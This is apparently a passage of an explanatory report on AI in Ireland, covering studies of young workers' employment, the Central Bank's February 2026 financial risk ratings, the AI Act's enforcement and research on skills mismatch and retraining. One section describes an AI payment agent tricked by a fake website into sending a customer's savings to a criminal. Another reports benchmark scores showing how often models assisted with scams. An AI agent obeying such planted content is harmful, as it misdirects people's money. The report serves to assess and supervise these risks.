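The finding comes from an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated in August. They use anonymised records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They divide occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and compare employment across these groups for workers of different ages.

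The 16 per cent was a regression estimate based on data to September 2025. It adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so that a company's overall decline wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of AI. The update's headline figure is a simpler comparison. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22 to 25 year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same measure gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and overall employment held up.

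Several details fit an AI explanation. The gap came from reduced hiring of young workers, while the rate at which they left exposed jobs fell. The declines were concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage data, people commonly have its model Claude do tasks for them rather than help them do the tasks. The pattern also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed technology firms from the sample. This matters for Ireland because a slump in the technology sector is the most obvious alternative explanation for the Irish figures.

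Adjusting for education weakens the result considerably. Among firms the researchers could follow from 2018, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach.

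A bigger concern is that ADP's clients may not resemble the rest of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in a large government survey, and the survey figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, also warns that estimates that allow for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. The 16 per cent that the Department quoted is one such estimate.

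### Did the trouble start before ChatGPT?

The most serious challenge concerns timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of unemployment in each broad group of occupations from monthly records of American unemployment insurance claims between 2015 and October 2025. The risk began rising in exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then levelled off. It moved with the US Federal Reserve's interest rate. Exposure to AI appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release, but the effect disappeared when the model included interest rates.

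New graduates may not qualify for unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes had, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more of the material that language models can handle found work faster, which makes it unlikely that AI had made their skills worthless.

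Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging. In their data, young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other young workers up to mid-2020 and later lost about 30. They calculate that 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic boom and the other 17 took exposed workers below where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The decline also continued after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall, which wouldn't be expected if borrowing costs were the cause.

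The two groups reach opposite results on interest rates partly because they measure the effect of rates differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of each occupation's sensitivity to rate changes before 2020, and found that allowing for this made almost no difference to their results. But they concede that these estimates mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how higher rates affected office work. Frank and colleagues' evidence on interest rates is limited because it comes from people claiming benefits after losing a job, whereas the payroll study found a shortage of new hires. Their LinkedIn data on job starts also end in December 2024, so they miss the most recent widening of the gap.

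Research outside Ireland has produced mixed results. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies that found declines for young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct fall in junior hiring. One study of online job postings in 110 economies found a relative decline in exposed occupations after ChatGPT. Another found that AI's apparent effect is much weaker after allowing for remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire people who need training. AI is therefore a plausible contributor to weak junior hiring, but these studies don't support applying the 16 per cent figure to Ireland.

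### What would settle it for Ireland

Explanations other than AI may be stronger in Ireland than in the United States, because the Irish decline is so concentrated in technology. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022. Many of the largest employers are American, so conditions in the United States also affect recruitment in Dublin. A change in American tax law in 2022 stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it, which may have discouraged hiring.

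The easiest test would be to extend the Department's chart backwards. Hrynczuk's series on technology workers starts in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and close to the end of the hiring boom, so it can't show whether youth employment was already falling. If the decline began in early 2022, AI could hardly have started it, although it might have prolonged it. Data from 2018 onwards would also show how much of the fall was a reversal of the boom.

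The payroll tax returns behind Box E, broken down by age and sector, would also show whether technology firms had stopped hiring young people or let more of them go. Departures concentrated in 2022 and 2023 would suggest a correction after the pandemic. AI would better explain low hiring that persisted as interest rates fell, though a lasting move of junior work to other countries could explain it too.

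Comparing occupations would be more revealing than either. If AI is responsible, employment of young accounts clerks in food factories and hospitals should be falling too, and young people in less exposed jobs at technology companies should be doing better than young programmers there. A slump in the technology industry would instead hurt young people across jobs at those companies and leave clerks elsewhere largely unaffected. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be harder to interpret, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A growing company may buy AI tools and hire graduates at the same time, and a struggling one may buy them to cut costs.

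From about 2027, it will be harder to tell whether AI is reducing the hiring of young people in technology. The number of Irish college applicants who put an ICT degree first fell from 4,067 in 2023 to 3,265 in 2026, according to Hrynczuk. Most of these applicants were still studying in early 2026, so the drop can't explain the decline in young technology workers up to then. But it will mean fewer graduates later, and young employment in technology could then fall even if employers want to hire.

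## February 2026: AI as a risk to the financial system

The Regulatory and Supervisory Outlook, written by the Central Bank's supervisors, examined what could harm financial firms and their customers over the following two years. It repeatedly identified AI as a source of risk. Whether AI was keeping young people out of work was a separate question for the Central Bank's economists.

### How the ratings work

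The Central Bank of Ireland groups ten risk areas under three themes: the economy and geopolitics, how firms operate and respond to change, and long-term forces such as climate change. It rates each area on a four-level scale. Risk is "limited" when conditions are benign and stable, and "moderate" when it is about normal for the business, like a bank's everyday risk that some borrowers won't repay. It is "significant" when conditions are getting worse, are very hard to predict or could change suddenly with investors' mood. It is "severe" when conditions are already very bad, or very likely to become so within about two years.

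The ratings are expert judgements informed by indicators, so nobody outside the Central Bank can recalculate them. Each rating also covers many kinds of firm, so a particular bank or insurer may be in much better or worse shape than the rating suggests.

The Central Bank shows the ratings as colours. It dropped inflation and interest rates from the list after that risk fell to moderate, so amber presumably means significant and red means severe, with amber/red in between.

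| Risk area | Rating | Since 2025 | How AI comes into the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and resilience | red | unchanged | faster and larger cyberattacks |
| Asset valuations and markets | amber/red | up | high prices of AI-related shares and debt |
| Liquidity and leverage | amber | unchanged | |
| Credit and counterparties | amber | unchanged | |
| Harm to consumers and investors | amber | unchanged | |
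| Financial crime | amber/red | unchanged | new tools for fraud |
| Risk management and risk transfer | amber | unchanged | |
| Data, modelling and AI | amber/red | up | tools bought from suppliers, weak oversight of models |
| Climate and environment | amber | unchanged | |
| Business models and strategy | amber | unchanged | |

AI is a factor in both areas where risk rose, but it isn't the supervisors' greatest concern. Only operations is rated red, and geopolitical tension and dependence on cloud computing matter there as well as AI. The AI rating also covers conventional statistical models and poor record-keeping, so it doesn't measure how much of the increase came from AI. The Central Bank does identify the spread of AI tools from outside suppliers as what has changed.

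The concern for markets is that investors have paid for profits that AI companies have yet to earn. Prices could fall if investors lose faith in the companies' huge spending or in how quickly other businesses will adopt AI. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could match leading models with much less investment, and markets then became volatile. AI companies also make up a large part of the American stock market, so a fall in their shares would affect many funds at once and could also affect Irish jobs and tax receipts. Holmes reported in *Global financial risks have intensified this year, Central Bank governor says* that the Central Bank's mid-2026 Financial Stability Review also pointed to the use of private credit (loans from funds and other non-bank lenders) to pay for AI.

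### Job losses are not on the list

AI job losses would most obviously hurt banks through their loans, because people who lose their jobs may stop paying their mortgages. That danger would belong under credit risk, where the Central Bank instead discussed tariffs and other economic shocks, cyberattacks that could damage borrowers' finances, and loose lending standards in global private credit. It noted that Irish borrowers had largely coped with recent shocks and higher interest rates, and it left the credit risk rating at amber.

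A wave of layoffs would count as an economic shock, so the category would include AI job losses if they became large. Nothing in the table suggests that the supervisors expected such losses within two years, which fits the Central Bank's forecast a month later that employment would keep growing.

In the entry on business models, which comes closer to the subject of jobs, the Central Bank warns that a global company could change the role of its Irish subsidiary with little notice. Staff might well lose their jobs as a result, but the entry is about whether firms remain viable and whether those that fail leave the market in an orderly way.

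### Models that firms did not build

Banks and insurers were using statistical models long before ChatGPT, but many more firms now buy AI tools from suppliers and rely on models for more of their decisions. A model learns from past data, so it can go wrong when conditions change. For example, if an insurer's model prices home insurance using thirty years of storm claims and storms then become more destructive, it will set prices too low. An insurer that bought the model from a supplier may not understand it well enough to notice. Storm Éowyn has already cost insurers more than €300 million, the most of any storm in Irish history.

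Bad data make this worse, and better computer systems don't always fix them. The Central Bank concluded from its inspections that faulty data often persist because of a firm's culture. Staff may not feel safe reporting figures they believe are wrong, or a model whose results have serious limits. The Central Bank also criticised firms that deal with immediate problems but not their causes. An AI tool that relies on such data would repeat the errors in its decisions.

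Dependence on suppliers is a separate problem, because a firm could lose access to a tool that works well. Four American companies hold about 70 per cent of the EU's cloud computing market, according to a European Parliament paper that the Central Bank cites. Restrictions on trade or technology could cut Irish firms off from AI services, so the Central Bank wants them to consider what they would do without their current suppliers.

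Bank of Ireland, a large commercial bank, shows how quickly this dependence can grow. The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland ‘accelerating’ AI’s role in fraud detection and financial guidance* (2026) reported in October that almost 7,000 of the bank's employees had completed training in AI services such as Microsoft Copilot. The bank also said that a generative AI tool launched in April had identified €55 million in potential tax refunds for customers. These services have benefits, but the more a bank relies on them, the more it would lose if a supplier withdrew them.

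The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already addresses this problem. It requires financial firms to know which technology their critical services depend on, check their suppliers and have a credible plan for leaving them. The Central Bank found that most firms had written the required policies but were still putting them into practice. It also suspected that firms were reporting too few incidents. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer another way to reduce dependence on the leading AI companies. The Central Bank considers some of them close in capability to closed models, but developers of open-weight models find it harder to prevent misuse.

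### Agents that can make payments

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal and a set of tools and works out the steps itself. Some financial firms already use agents in their internal operations. Technology companies, payment firms and card providers have developed protocols, or shared technical rules, that let agents make payments. The Central Bank saw early signs of their use in parts of European finance, including cryptocurrency transactions, though the vast majority of transactions still went through traditional channels.

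Agents are hard to supervise because one agent may combine several language models with other software, and its developer and user may not fully understand how the parts will behave together. For example, a customer might tell an agent to move spare cash to the best savings account available, and a fake website might trick the agent into sending the money to a criminal. The customer authorised the agent but never saw the payment, so it may be unclear whether the customer, the bank or the agent's developer should bear the loss. In February the Central Bank responded by continuing to monitor how firms and customers use agents.

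### Fraud

Fraud is a more immediate problem. Generative AI lets people with little technical skill produce convincing scams quickly and in large numbers. The Central Bank cites an estimate from the EU's cybersecurity agency that AI supported more than 80 per cent of phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or other sensitive information) worldwide in early 2025. The estimate probably includes messages that a chatbot only polished, so it is better evidence of how widely criminals use AI than of how much extra fraud AI has caused.

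In November 2026, The Irish Times' *Most compliance experts think AI now being used for financial fraud* (2026) reported on a survey in which compliance specialists increasingly saw AI threats as a "growing systemic risk" to Irish finance. These specialists deal with financial crime at work, so their opinion is some evidence of the risk, but an opinion survey can't measure losses. Banks also use AI to detect fraud, and the Central Bank expects it to strengthen both attackers and defenders. Whether fraud gets worse will depend partly on which group adopts AI faster.

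### A test of models that are now obsolete

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. To show how unreliable these safeguards can be, the Central Bank reproduced some results from AIR-Bench 2024, an academic benchmark. Researchers had given harmful requests to 22 models and recorded how often each one refused. Scores range from 0, for a model that refused no requests, to 1, for a model that refused them all. The table shows scores for five of the models, along with averages for all 22 calculated from the rounded scores.

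| Model | Scams | Insurance eligibility | Credit eligibility | Other financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B (Meta) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DBRX Instruct (Databricks) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

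A model that does well in one category may do badly in another. Llama refused most requests for help with scams but very few about who should get insurance. Newer versions weren't always more cautious. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.7 on scams, and the January 2024 version scored 0.3. A bank that tests a supplier's model once and then accepts every update could end up with weaker safeguards than the ones it approved.

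The scores are almost no guide to the tools that banks use now, because all 22 models date from 2023 or 2024 and their developers had replaced them long before December 2026. The Central Bank acknowledged that newer versions had come out and that current results "may differ somewhat", which is an understatement given how fast the field moves. Refusals are also a narrow measure of safety, because a model could refuse every request to write a scam email and still give a customer bad advice about a pension.

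Regardless of the individual scores, the Central Bank concludes that firms should test their own safeguards and supervisors should carry out robust evaluations. That may be difficult, because it considers the methods for assessing AI's risks to consumers to be badly underdeveloped, and public authorities have only a tiny fraction of the leading AI companies' resources for safety testing. The Central Bank planned to do more evaluations itself.

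### What firms have to do

The Central Bank set four standards for firms that deploy AI. A lender that wants a model to assess loan applications, for example, has to be sure that AI is appropriate for the task. It has to establish who is accountable, keep human oversight of the decisions and be able to explain them. Its controls have to match the scale and sensitivity of the system, so a model that helps decide who gets a mortgage needs much closer checking than one that summarises meetings. The lender also has to meet its obligations under the EU's AI Act, including on transparency.

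Explaining decisions may be the hardest of these. A large language model can give a plausible reason for rejecting an applicant that has little to do with how it reached the result, and the standards do not specify how good an explanation must be. In an Ipsos survey that the Central Bank cites, 78 per cent of Irish respondents wanted more transparency about AI in products and services, and 46 per cent were concerned about bias and discrimination.

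The standards add fairly little to the law, since the Central Bank believes existing rules already cover many of AI's risks. One of those rules is the Senior Executive Accountability Regime, which requires firms to set out what each senior executive is responsible for. The Central Bank planned to assess how firms had implemented it. An executive formally responsible for lending would find it hard to blame a supplier's model for unfair decisions.

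Makhlouf returned to the subject on 8 October 2026, at a book launch in Dublin. According to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI* (2026), he said that bank directors need enough expertise to judge what AI can offer and where it may fall short, and should be ready to challenge management. He thought clearly defined roles could help people take responsibility and raise concerns, which inspectors had found to be a difficulty with faulty data too. He announced no change of policy but called for fewer overlapping requirements, which may be hard to achieve while firms are adding the AI Act to the rules they already follow.

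### The AI Act in Irish finance

The AI Act, which came into force in 2024, prohibits some uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are mainly systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, because they affect access to essential services. Many other uses the Central Bank describes, such as writing code, answering customers' questions and managing portfolios, are not classed as high-risk, so the older rules matter more for them.

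Ireland has divided enforcement of the AI Act among fifteen public bodies, from the Central Bank to the railway regulator, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland designates AI Act enforcement bodies*. In February 2026, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) set out the Central Bank's role as the market surveillance authority for regulated financial services, which means it checks whether AI systems in that sector comply with the Act. LexBlog explained that this role covers prohibited and high-risk systems used by regulated financial institutions.

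The government published the Bill itself on 17 June. It amended the Central Bank Act 1942 and created a system of adjudication and criminal penalties, according to Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of the Irish parliament. William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) noted that, in an important change from February, the new AI Office of Ireland would coordinate the other bodies but no longer be a market surveillance authority.

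President Catherine Connolly signed the Bill, which became the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*. In early August the government appointed the AI Office's chairwoman and board (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026). Dividing supervision among fifteen bodies lets supervisors who already know a bank's lending business examine its AI as well. But the bodies may interpret the same law differently, so consistency depends largely on how well the AI Office coordinates them.

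The timing of the high-risk rules matters most to borrowers and insurance customers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules until December 2027. If the delay went ahead, the Central Bank would have to rely on older laws for another year when dealing with a lender whose model treated applicants unfairly.

The Central Bank's authority is also limited. The EU's AI Office, which is separate from Ireland's, supervises the most advanced AI models across the Union. The Central Bank can hold an Irish lender responsible for how it uses such a model, but the EU office would be responsible for making the developer fix weak safeguards.

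## March 2026: the Central Bank article on workers, skills and retraining

The supervisors' February report left work and wages to the Central Bank's economic staff. In their March article, *Digital Transformation*, Yadav and McIndoe-Calder examined whether workers can move into other jobs if AI makes theirs scarcer, which can't be determined from forecasts of total employment.

The 44-page article has four findings. Some workers may have to leave their occupations because AI could do much of their work and is unlikely to help them do it. Demand for AI skills comes mainly from ICT, finance and professional services. In fields such as ICT and engineering, employers want more highly skilled people than Ireland is adding. But a lack of the right digital skills makes it harder to change occupation, so people who lose work may be unable to take the jobs that need filling. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder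 concluded that the government should aim retraining at the workers most likely to be affected.

### One worker in seven

The estimate that attracted most attention was that at least 14 per cent of the current workforce may be in jobs with high exposure to AI and low potential for augmentation. That is about 395,000 of the 2.818 million people at work in 2025. If "workforce" also includes unemployed people, the number is nearer 414,000.

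Yadav and McIndoe-Calder hedged this estimate twice. "At least" means the true share could be higher, and "may be" allows for jobs they have put in the wrong group. Kelly dropped both qualifications when he presented the figure as one in seven. Neither version is a forecast of redundancies.

The government's 2024 study had put 30 per cent of workers, more than 800,000 people, in occupations where AI could substitute for them. The difference must come from how the two studies classify jobs. If it reflected a real change in the jobs people do, about 400,000 workers would have had to leave the at-risk occupations in less than two years, which would have been obvious in the employment statistics.

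The most likely reason is a stricter definition of "high" and "low". The government split occupations at the median. Small changes to the cut-off have a large effect because a job must have both high exposure and low complementarity to count as at risk. The table shows this for an imaginary country where all occupations are the same size and exposure is unrelated to complementarity.

| Occupations that count as having high exposure | Occupations that count as having low complementarity | Share of workers at risk |
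|---|---|---|
| top 50 per cent | bottom 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| top 40 per cent | bottom 40 per cent | 16 per cent |
| top 37 per cent | bottom 37 per cent | 14 per cent |
| top 25 per cent | bottom 25 per cent | 6 per cent |

Moving each cut-off by 13 points lowers the at-risk share from 25 to 14 per cent. Ireland's actual share with median cut-offs is 30 per cent, so the cut-offs would have to be slightly stricter still to reach 14. The two estimates could therefore come from very similar rankings of occupations, although this is an inference because Yadav and McIndoe-Calder do not give their cut-offs in the article's abstract.

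The studies may also have measured different things. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder wrote about "AI and digital automation technologies", a wider subject than the ten AI applications behind the government's scores. Those scores leave out robots, as the government acknowledged. A measure that included factory automation would rank machine operators higher and could push some office jobs below the cut-off.

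The choice of complementarity measure also affects how occupations are grouped. In slides from May 2026, the Department of Finance (2026) described its four groups as a split at the medians of AIOE and C-AIOE, the index that already combines exposure with complementarity. Taken literally, that differs from splitting on complementarity alone. For example, the median complementarity is 0.58, so on complementarity alone an occupation with an exposure of 6.8 and a complementarity of 0.60 is likely to benefit from AI, while one with an exposure of 6.2 and a complementarity of 0.56 is at risk. Their C-AIOE scores are 4.8 and 4.7, so if the median C-AIOE lay between those scores, the occupations would swap groups.

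If Yadav and McIndoe-Calder used much the same ranking as the government but with stricter cut-offs, their 14 per cent are the clearest cases within the government's 30 per cent, and it would make sense to help them first. If they used a different ranking, the two groups may contain different people, and a training scheme designed for one group would miss some workers in the other.

### Where employers want AI skills

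Demand for AI-related skills has so far been concentrated in ICT, finance and professional services, which together employ 20 per cent of the workforce. That figure covers everyone who works in those sectors, including receptionists, security guards and many accountants whose employers have not asked for AI skills.

Many of the workers at risk must be outside the three sectors. If all 14 per cent worked in them, they would make up 70 per cent of the staff there, which is implausible because hospitals, councils and factories also employ office workers. If a third of the staff in the three sectors had at-risk jobs, that would account for about 190,000 people and leave just over 200,000 in the rest of the economy, where employers advertise for few AI skills.

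The national count of 395,000 does not distinguish between these two groups, which face different problems. An accounts clerk at a software company may be able to retrain and stay with the same employer, which already hires people with AI skills and knows the clerk's work. An accounts clerk at a meat plant would probably have to change employer and industry as well as occupation.

AI may be in use beyond the three sectors where demand for AI skills is concentrated. Researchers usually measure demand for skills from the wording of job advertisements, as the Department of Finance did with its figures from Indeed. A hospital that buys an AI system for booking appointments and trains its existing staff to use it doesn't need to advertise for anyone. AI could therefore change work in a sector well before job advertisements there mention AI skills.

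### A shortage of skilled workers

Yadav and McIndoe-Calder also found that demand for highly skilled workers was "running ahead of new domestic supply" in key fields such as ICT and engineering. The Central Bank's economists used this finding in Box E of the March Bulletin, where they otherwise explained why young people were finding it harder to get work. The Bank suggested that the high demand could create opportunities for younger workers in the coming years if it continues.

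Box E describes the shortage as one of AI-related skills, whereas the article's abstract refers to highly skilled workers. A company may struggle to find a chemical engineer or a network administrator without needing either to know anything about machine learning. Box E's wording therefore makes the finding seem like stronger evidence of an AI boom than it is.

Other official bodies were less worried about the supply of skills. When the government published Smyth's note in November 2025, a minister welcomed "strong demand for AI skills matched by solid supply", according to the Irish Government. ESRI (2025), a presentation on emerging technologies by the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin, reported that Irish universities were supplying enough new entrants to meet demand over the medium term.

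Part of the disagreement comes from what each body counted. "New domestic supply" leaves out immigration, which is a large source of Irish labour. The labour force grew by 68,800 in the year to the last quarter of 2025, and population change accounted for 44,000 of that growth, which the Central Bank considered consistent with continued net immigration. Companies can therefore fill posts even when Irish colleges produce too few graduates. The government also had reason to emphasise a plentiful supply of skills, because this helps to attract foreign employers.

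ESRI's result concerns people starting their careers, while "highly skilled" may well mean experienced. That would also explain how there could be a shortage of technology workers even though the Department of Finance had reported in February that young people's employment in technology had fallen. A firm can be short of engineers with ten years' experience and still cut its graduate intake. If so, the shortage will do little for a payroll clerk who completes a programming course, because the clerk would be competing with new graduates for junior posts, which seem to be getting scarcer.

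Hiring in general also showed signs of weakening. Irish job postings on Indeed were 7.6 per cent lower in February 2026 than a year earlier. Vacancies across the economy rose relative to jobs in 2025, but the Central Bank attributed the entire rise to the public sector. Private-sector vacancies had been falling since 2023 as unemployment rose, which is the normal pattern when demand for workers weakens. None of these figures is specific to ICT or engineering, so they don't contradict Yadav and McIndoe-Calder, but they suggest that a shortage in a few fields won't absorb large numbers of people from other fields.

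### Measuring the distance between two occupations

The article's fourth finding is that digital skill mismatch is a significant barrier to occupational mobility. The greater the mismatch between two occupations, the less likely a worker is to move from one to the other. *New Technologies, Digital Skills, and Occupational Mobility* (Yadav, McHale and Galetti, 2026), a more technical paper published by the Central Bank in the same month, combines two sources of data to estimate how much mismatch holds workers back. McHale and Galetti are at the University of Galway.

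The article takes its skills data from ESCO, the EU's classification of skills and occupations, which lists the knowledge and skills each occupation requires. It turns each list into a skill vector, a row of numbers with one entry per skill, and compares the vectors to measure how different two occupations are. Its data on actual moves between occupations come from Ireland's Labour Force Survey, which covers the same households in successive quarters, so researchers can see when someone changes occupation.

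A small invented example shows how such a comparison works. It uses eight skills and three occupations, where ESCO has thousands of both.

| Skill | Payroll clerk | Personnel assistant | Data analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping accurate records | yes | yes | yes |
| Using spreadsheets | yes | yes | yes |
| Answering staff queries | yes | yes | |
| Applying employment rules | yes | yes | |
| Interviewing applicants | | yes | |
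| Searching databases | | | yes |
| Programming | | | yes |
| Statistics | | | yes |

One common measure of mismatch, based on the angle between two vectors, is

mismatch = 1 − S ÷ √(A × B)

where S is the number of skills the two occupations share, and A and B are the numbers of skills that each one needs. The result is 0 for identical occupations and 1 for occupations with nothing in common. The payroll clerk needs four skills and shares all of them with the personnel assistant, who needs five. Their mismatch is 1 − 4 ÷ √20, or 0.11. The clerk shares only two skills with the data analyst, which gives a mismatch of 0.55.

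If the clerk then takes a course in databases and statistics, the clerk has six skills, four of which the analyst also needs. The mismatch falls to 1 − 4 ÷ √30, or 0.27, half what it was before, even though the course did not teach programming.

The three skills that separate the clerk from the analyst are all digital or mathematical, even though the clerk already uses a computer all day. People who work with software can still be far from qualified for the jobs employers most want to fill.

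### Gravity and matching

Mismatch alone doesn't determine how many people move between two occupations. More people will move between two large occupations than between two tiny ones, even if the tiny ones are more alike. Economists deal with this by using a gravity model, borrowed from research on trade, where large economies trade more with each other and distance reduces trade. A standard version for occupations is

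ln F = a + b − β × M

F is the expected number of moves from one occupation to another, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term a reflects how many people leave the first occupation, b reflects how many the second takes in, and M is the mismatch between them. The coefficient β (beta) measures how strongly mismatch discourages moves, so if β is 0, skills make no difference.

Suppose β is 2 and there are equal numbers of openings for personnel assistants and data analysts. Skill mismatch then cuts the clerks' moves into personnel work to about 80 per cent of what they would be if the old and new jobs used identical skills, and their moves into data analysis to 33 per cent. Nearly two and a half times as many clerks go into personnel work as into data analysis. If every clerk took the course, moves into data analysis would rise by about three-quarters.

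Yadav and colleagues found that greater mismatch significantly reduces mobility, but their abstract gives the direction of the effect and not its size, so the value of 2 for β is only an illustration. The size matters for policy because if β were 0.2, the same course would raise the number of moves by only about 6 per cent, and money spent on it might do more good elsewhere.

They combined the gravity model with a matching model, which accounts for the two decisions a move requires. The clerk has to want the analyst's job, and an employer has to prefer the clerk to the other applicants. How many clerks become analysts therefore depends on who else applies and what else the clerks could do.

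This limits what retraining can achieve. A course makes clerks better candidates but doesn't create analyst jobs. If there are 500 openings and 2,000 qualified applicants, training another 1,000 people mostly changes who gets the jobs. Where employers can't fill posts, the same course could increase employment. The case for retraining therefore depends on the shortage of skilled workers being real and on employers being willing to hire newly trained people.

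Yadav and colleagues also found that mismatch limits moves between digitally intensive occupations more strongly, so β would be larger for those pairs. At a β of 4, the mismatch of 0.55 between clerk and analyst would cut moves to about 11 per cent of the level for identical skills, compared with 33 per cent before. A plausible reason is that digital skills are specific and easy to test. An employer can teach a new hotel receptionist the booking system in a week, but won't hire a database administrator who has never managed a database.

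Basic digital skills may therefore not be enough to move from one computer-based job to another. Some clerks could find it easier to move to an occupation that uses fewer digital skills than to one that uses more, though the work might pay less.

### Easy to enter, hard to leave

Yadav and colleagues found large differences in the cost of moving between different pairs of occupations. These costs can include course fees, months without pay, a professional licence, a lower starting salary or employers' reluctance to consider outsiders. Researchers can't observe most of them directly, so they infer them from how many people move. If two occupations are large and similar but hardly anyone goes from one to the other, the model assigns that move a high cost.

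By this measure of costs, occupations that are easier to enter tend to be harder to leave. The angle measure above can't produce this pattern, because it gives the same mismatch for a move from clerk to analyst as for the reverse. The pattern makes sense if the difficulty of a move depends on the skills a person lacks, since a job that requires few skills is open to almost everyone but does little to qualify them for other work. Suppose a shop assistant needs three skills, and an office manager needs those three and five more. The manager could start work in the shop tomorrow, but the shop assistant would have to learn five skills to become a manager.

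This is consistent with high staff turnover in shops and bars, because workers can change employers without changing occupation, as a barman does when he works in four pubs in two years.

Missing skills may not fully explain why people stay in easily entered occupations. A technician who takes a warehouse job after being made redundant may find a year later that employers consider their old skills out of date. Some people stay because the hours suit them, and a model based on moves between occupations can't easily distinguish them from people who are stuck.

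Yadav and colleagues described the result as bottlenecks. If AI reduced the number of clerical jobs, many clerks would move into occupations where they could find work quickly, and might then find it hard to leave. They would also compete with the young people and others who already rely on those occupations. Employment figures would miss most of the damage, because unemployment might barely rise while many people ended up in work that used fewer of their skills and probably paid less.

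It also makes a case for retraining early. A payroll clerk who retrains while still employed can build on a clerk's skills and recent experience. After two years of working in a shop, the same clerk may be further from a better job.

### How far the mobility evidence goes

The two publications differ in how strongly they describe the link between mismatch and mobility. In the technical paper, mismatch "significantly reduces" mobility. In the article, Yadav and McIndoe-Calder wrote that higher mismatch is "associated with" a lower probability of moving, although they too called mismatch a barrier.

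The weaker wording is safer because occupations with similar skills are often alike in other ways that make moves common, such as pay, location and employer. A nurse who becomes a midwife already has many of the skills, but has probably also worked in the same hospital and knows the people who do the hiring. A course that taught an outsider the skills wouldn't provide that experience or those contacts, so it could lead to fewer moves than the gravity equation suggests.

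Workers may also stay in their jobs for reasons unrelated to skills. In 2025, 89.4 per cent of workers were in the same job as in the previous period, up 0.6 percentage points. The Central Bank of Ireland took this as a sign that workers prefer security when the economy is uncertain. It expected any further decline in mobility to weaken workers' bargaining power and hold back wages.

The small number of movers limits the detail in the results. With 100 occupations there are 9,900 possible moves, and a household survey will record few or no examples of most of them. The average effect of mismatch across all occupations is therefore much easier to estimate reliably than the effect of a particular move, such as from payroll clerk to data analyst. A training agency deciding which courses to fund would want estimates for particular moves.

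Skill distances also change as technology does. Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli (2026), in *Digitalization, Change in Skill Distance Between Occupations and Occupational Mobility*, studied French workers during the spread of digital technology in the 2010s. Most occupations became more digital, but only some pairs came to need more similar skills, and others grew further apart. Mobility between some occupations also increased.

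AI could also change the skills that jobs require, and do so faster. If software took over the analyst's programming and database searches, the analyst in the example would need only three skills, and the mismatch with the payroll clerk would fall from 0.55 to 0.42 without any retraining. If the analyst's job instead came to require new skills, such as checking an AI system's statistical work, the mismatch would grow. A measure built from ESCO's current lists can't show which will happen. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder acknowledged that their findings reflect current conditions and that more analysis would be needed as AI develops.

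### What the authors recommended

Yadav and McIndoe-Calder saw "a role to play" for public policy in directing retraining help to "the most exposed occupations and sectors", so that the workforce can adapt. The abstract's summary of this recommendation doesn't include a budget, a number of training places or a date, and it doesn't assign the task to an agency.

If ministers take "most exposed" literally, it is a poor guide to who should qualify, because it would include doctors and barristers. The findings point to a narrower group of workers with high exposure and low potential for augmentation.

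Targeting by sector would be less precise than targeting by occupation. Finance and ICT are the most exposed sectors, but they also employ many of the people whose skills are in greatest demand. A scheme for everyone in ICT would pay to retrain some software engineers who could find another job within weeks, and it would exclude a clerk at a meat plant. The practical advantage of targeting by sector is that an agency can reach many workers at once through a few large employers.

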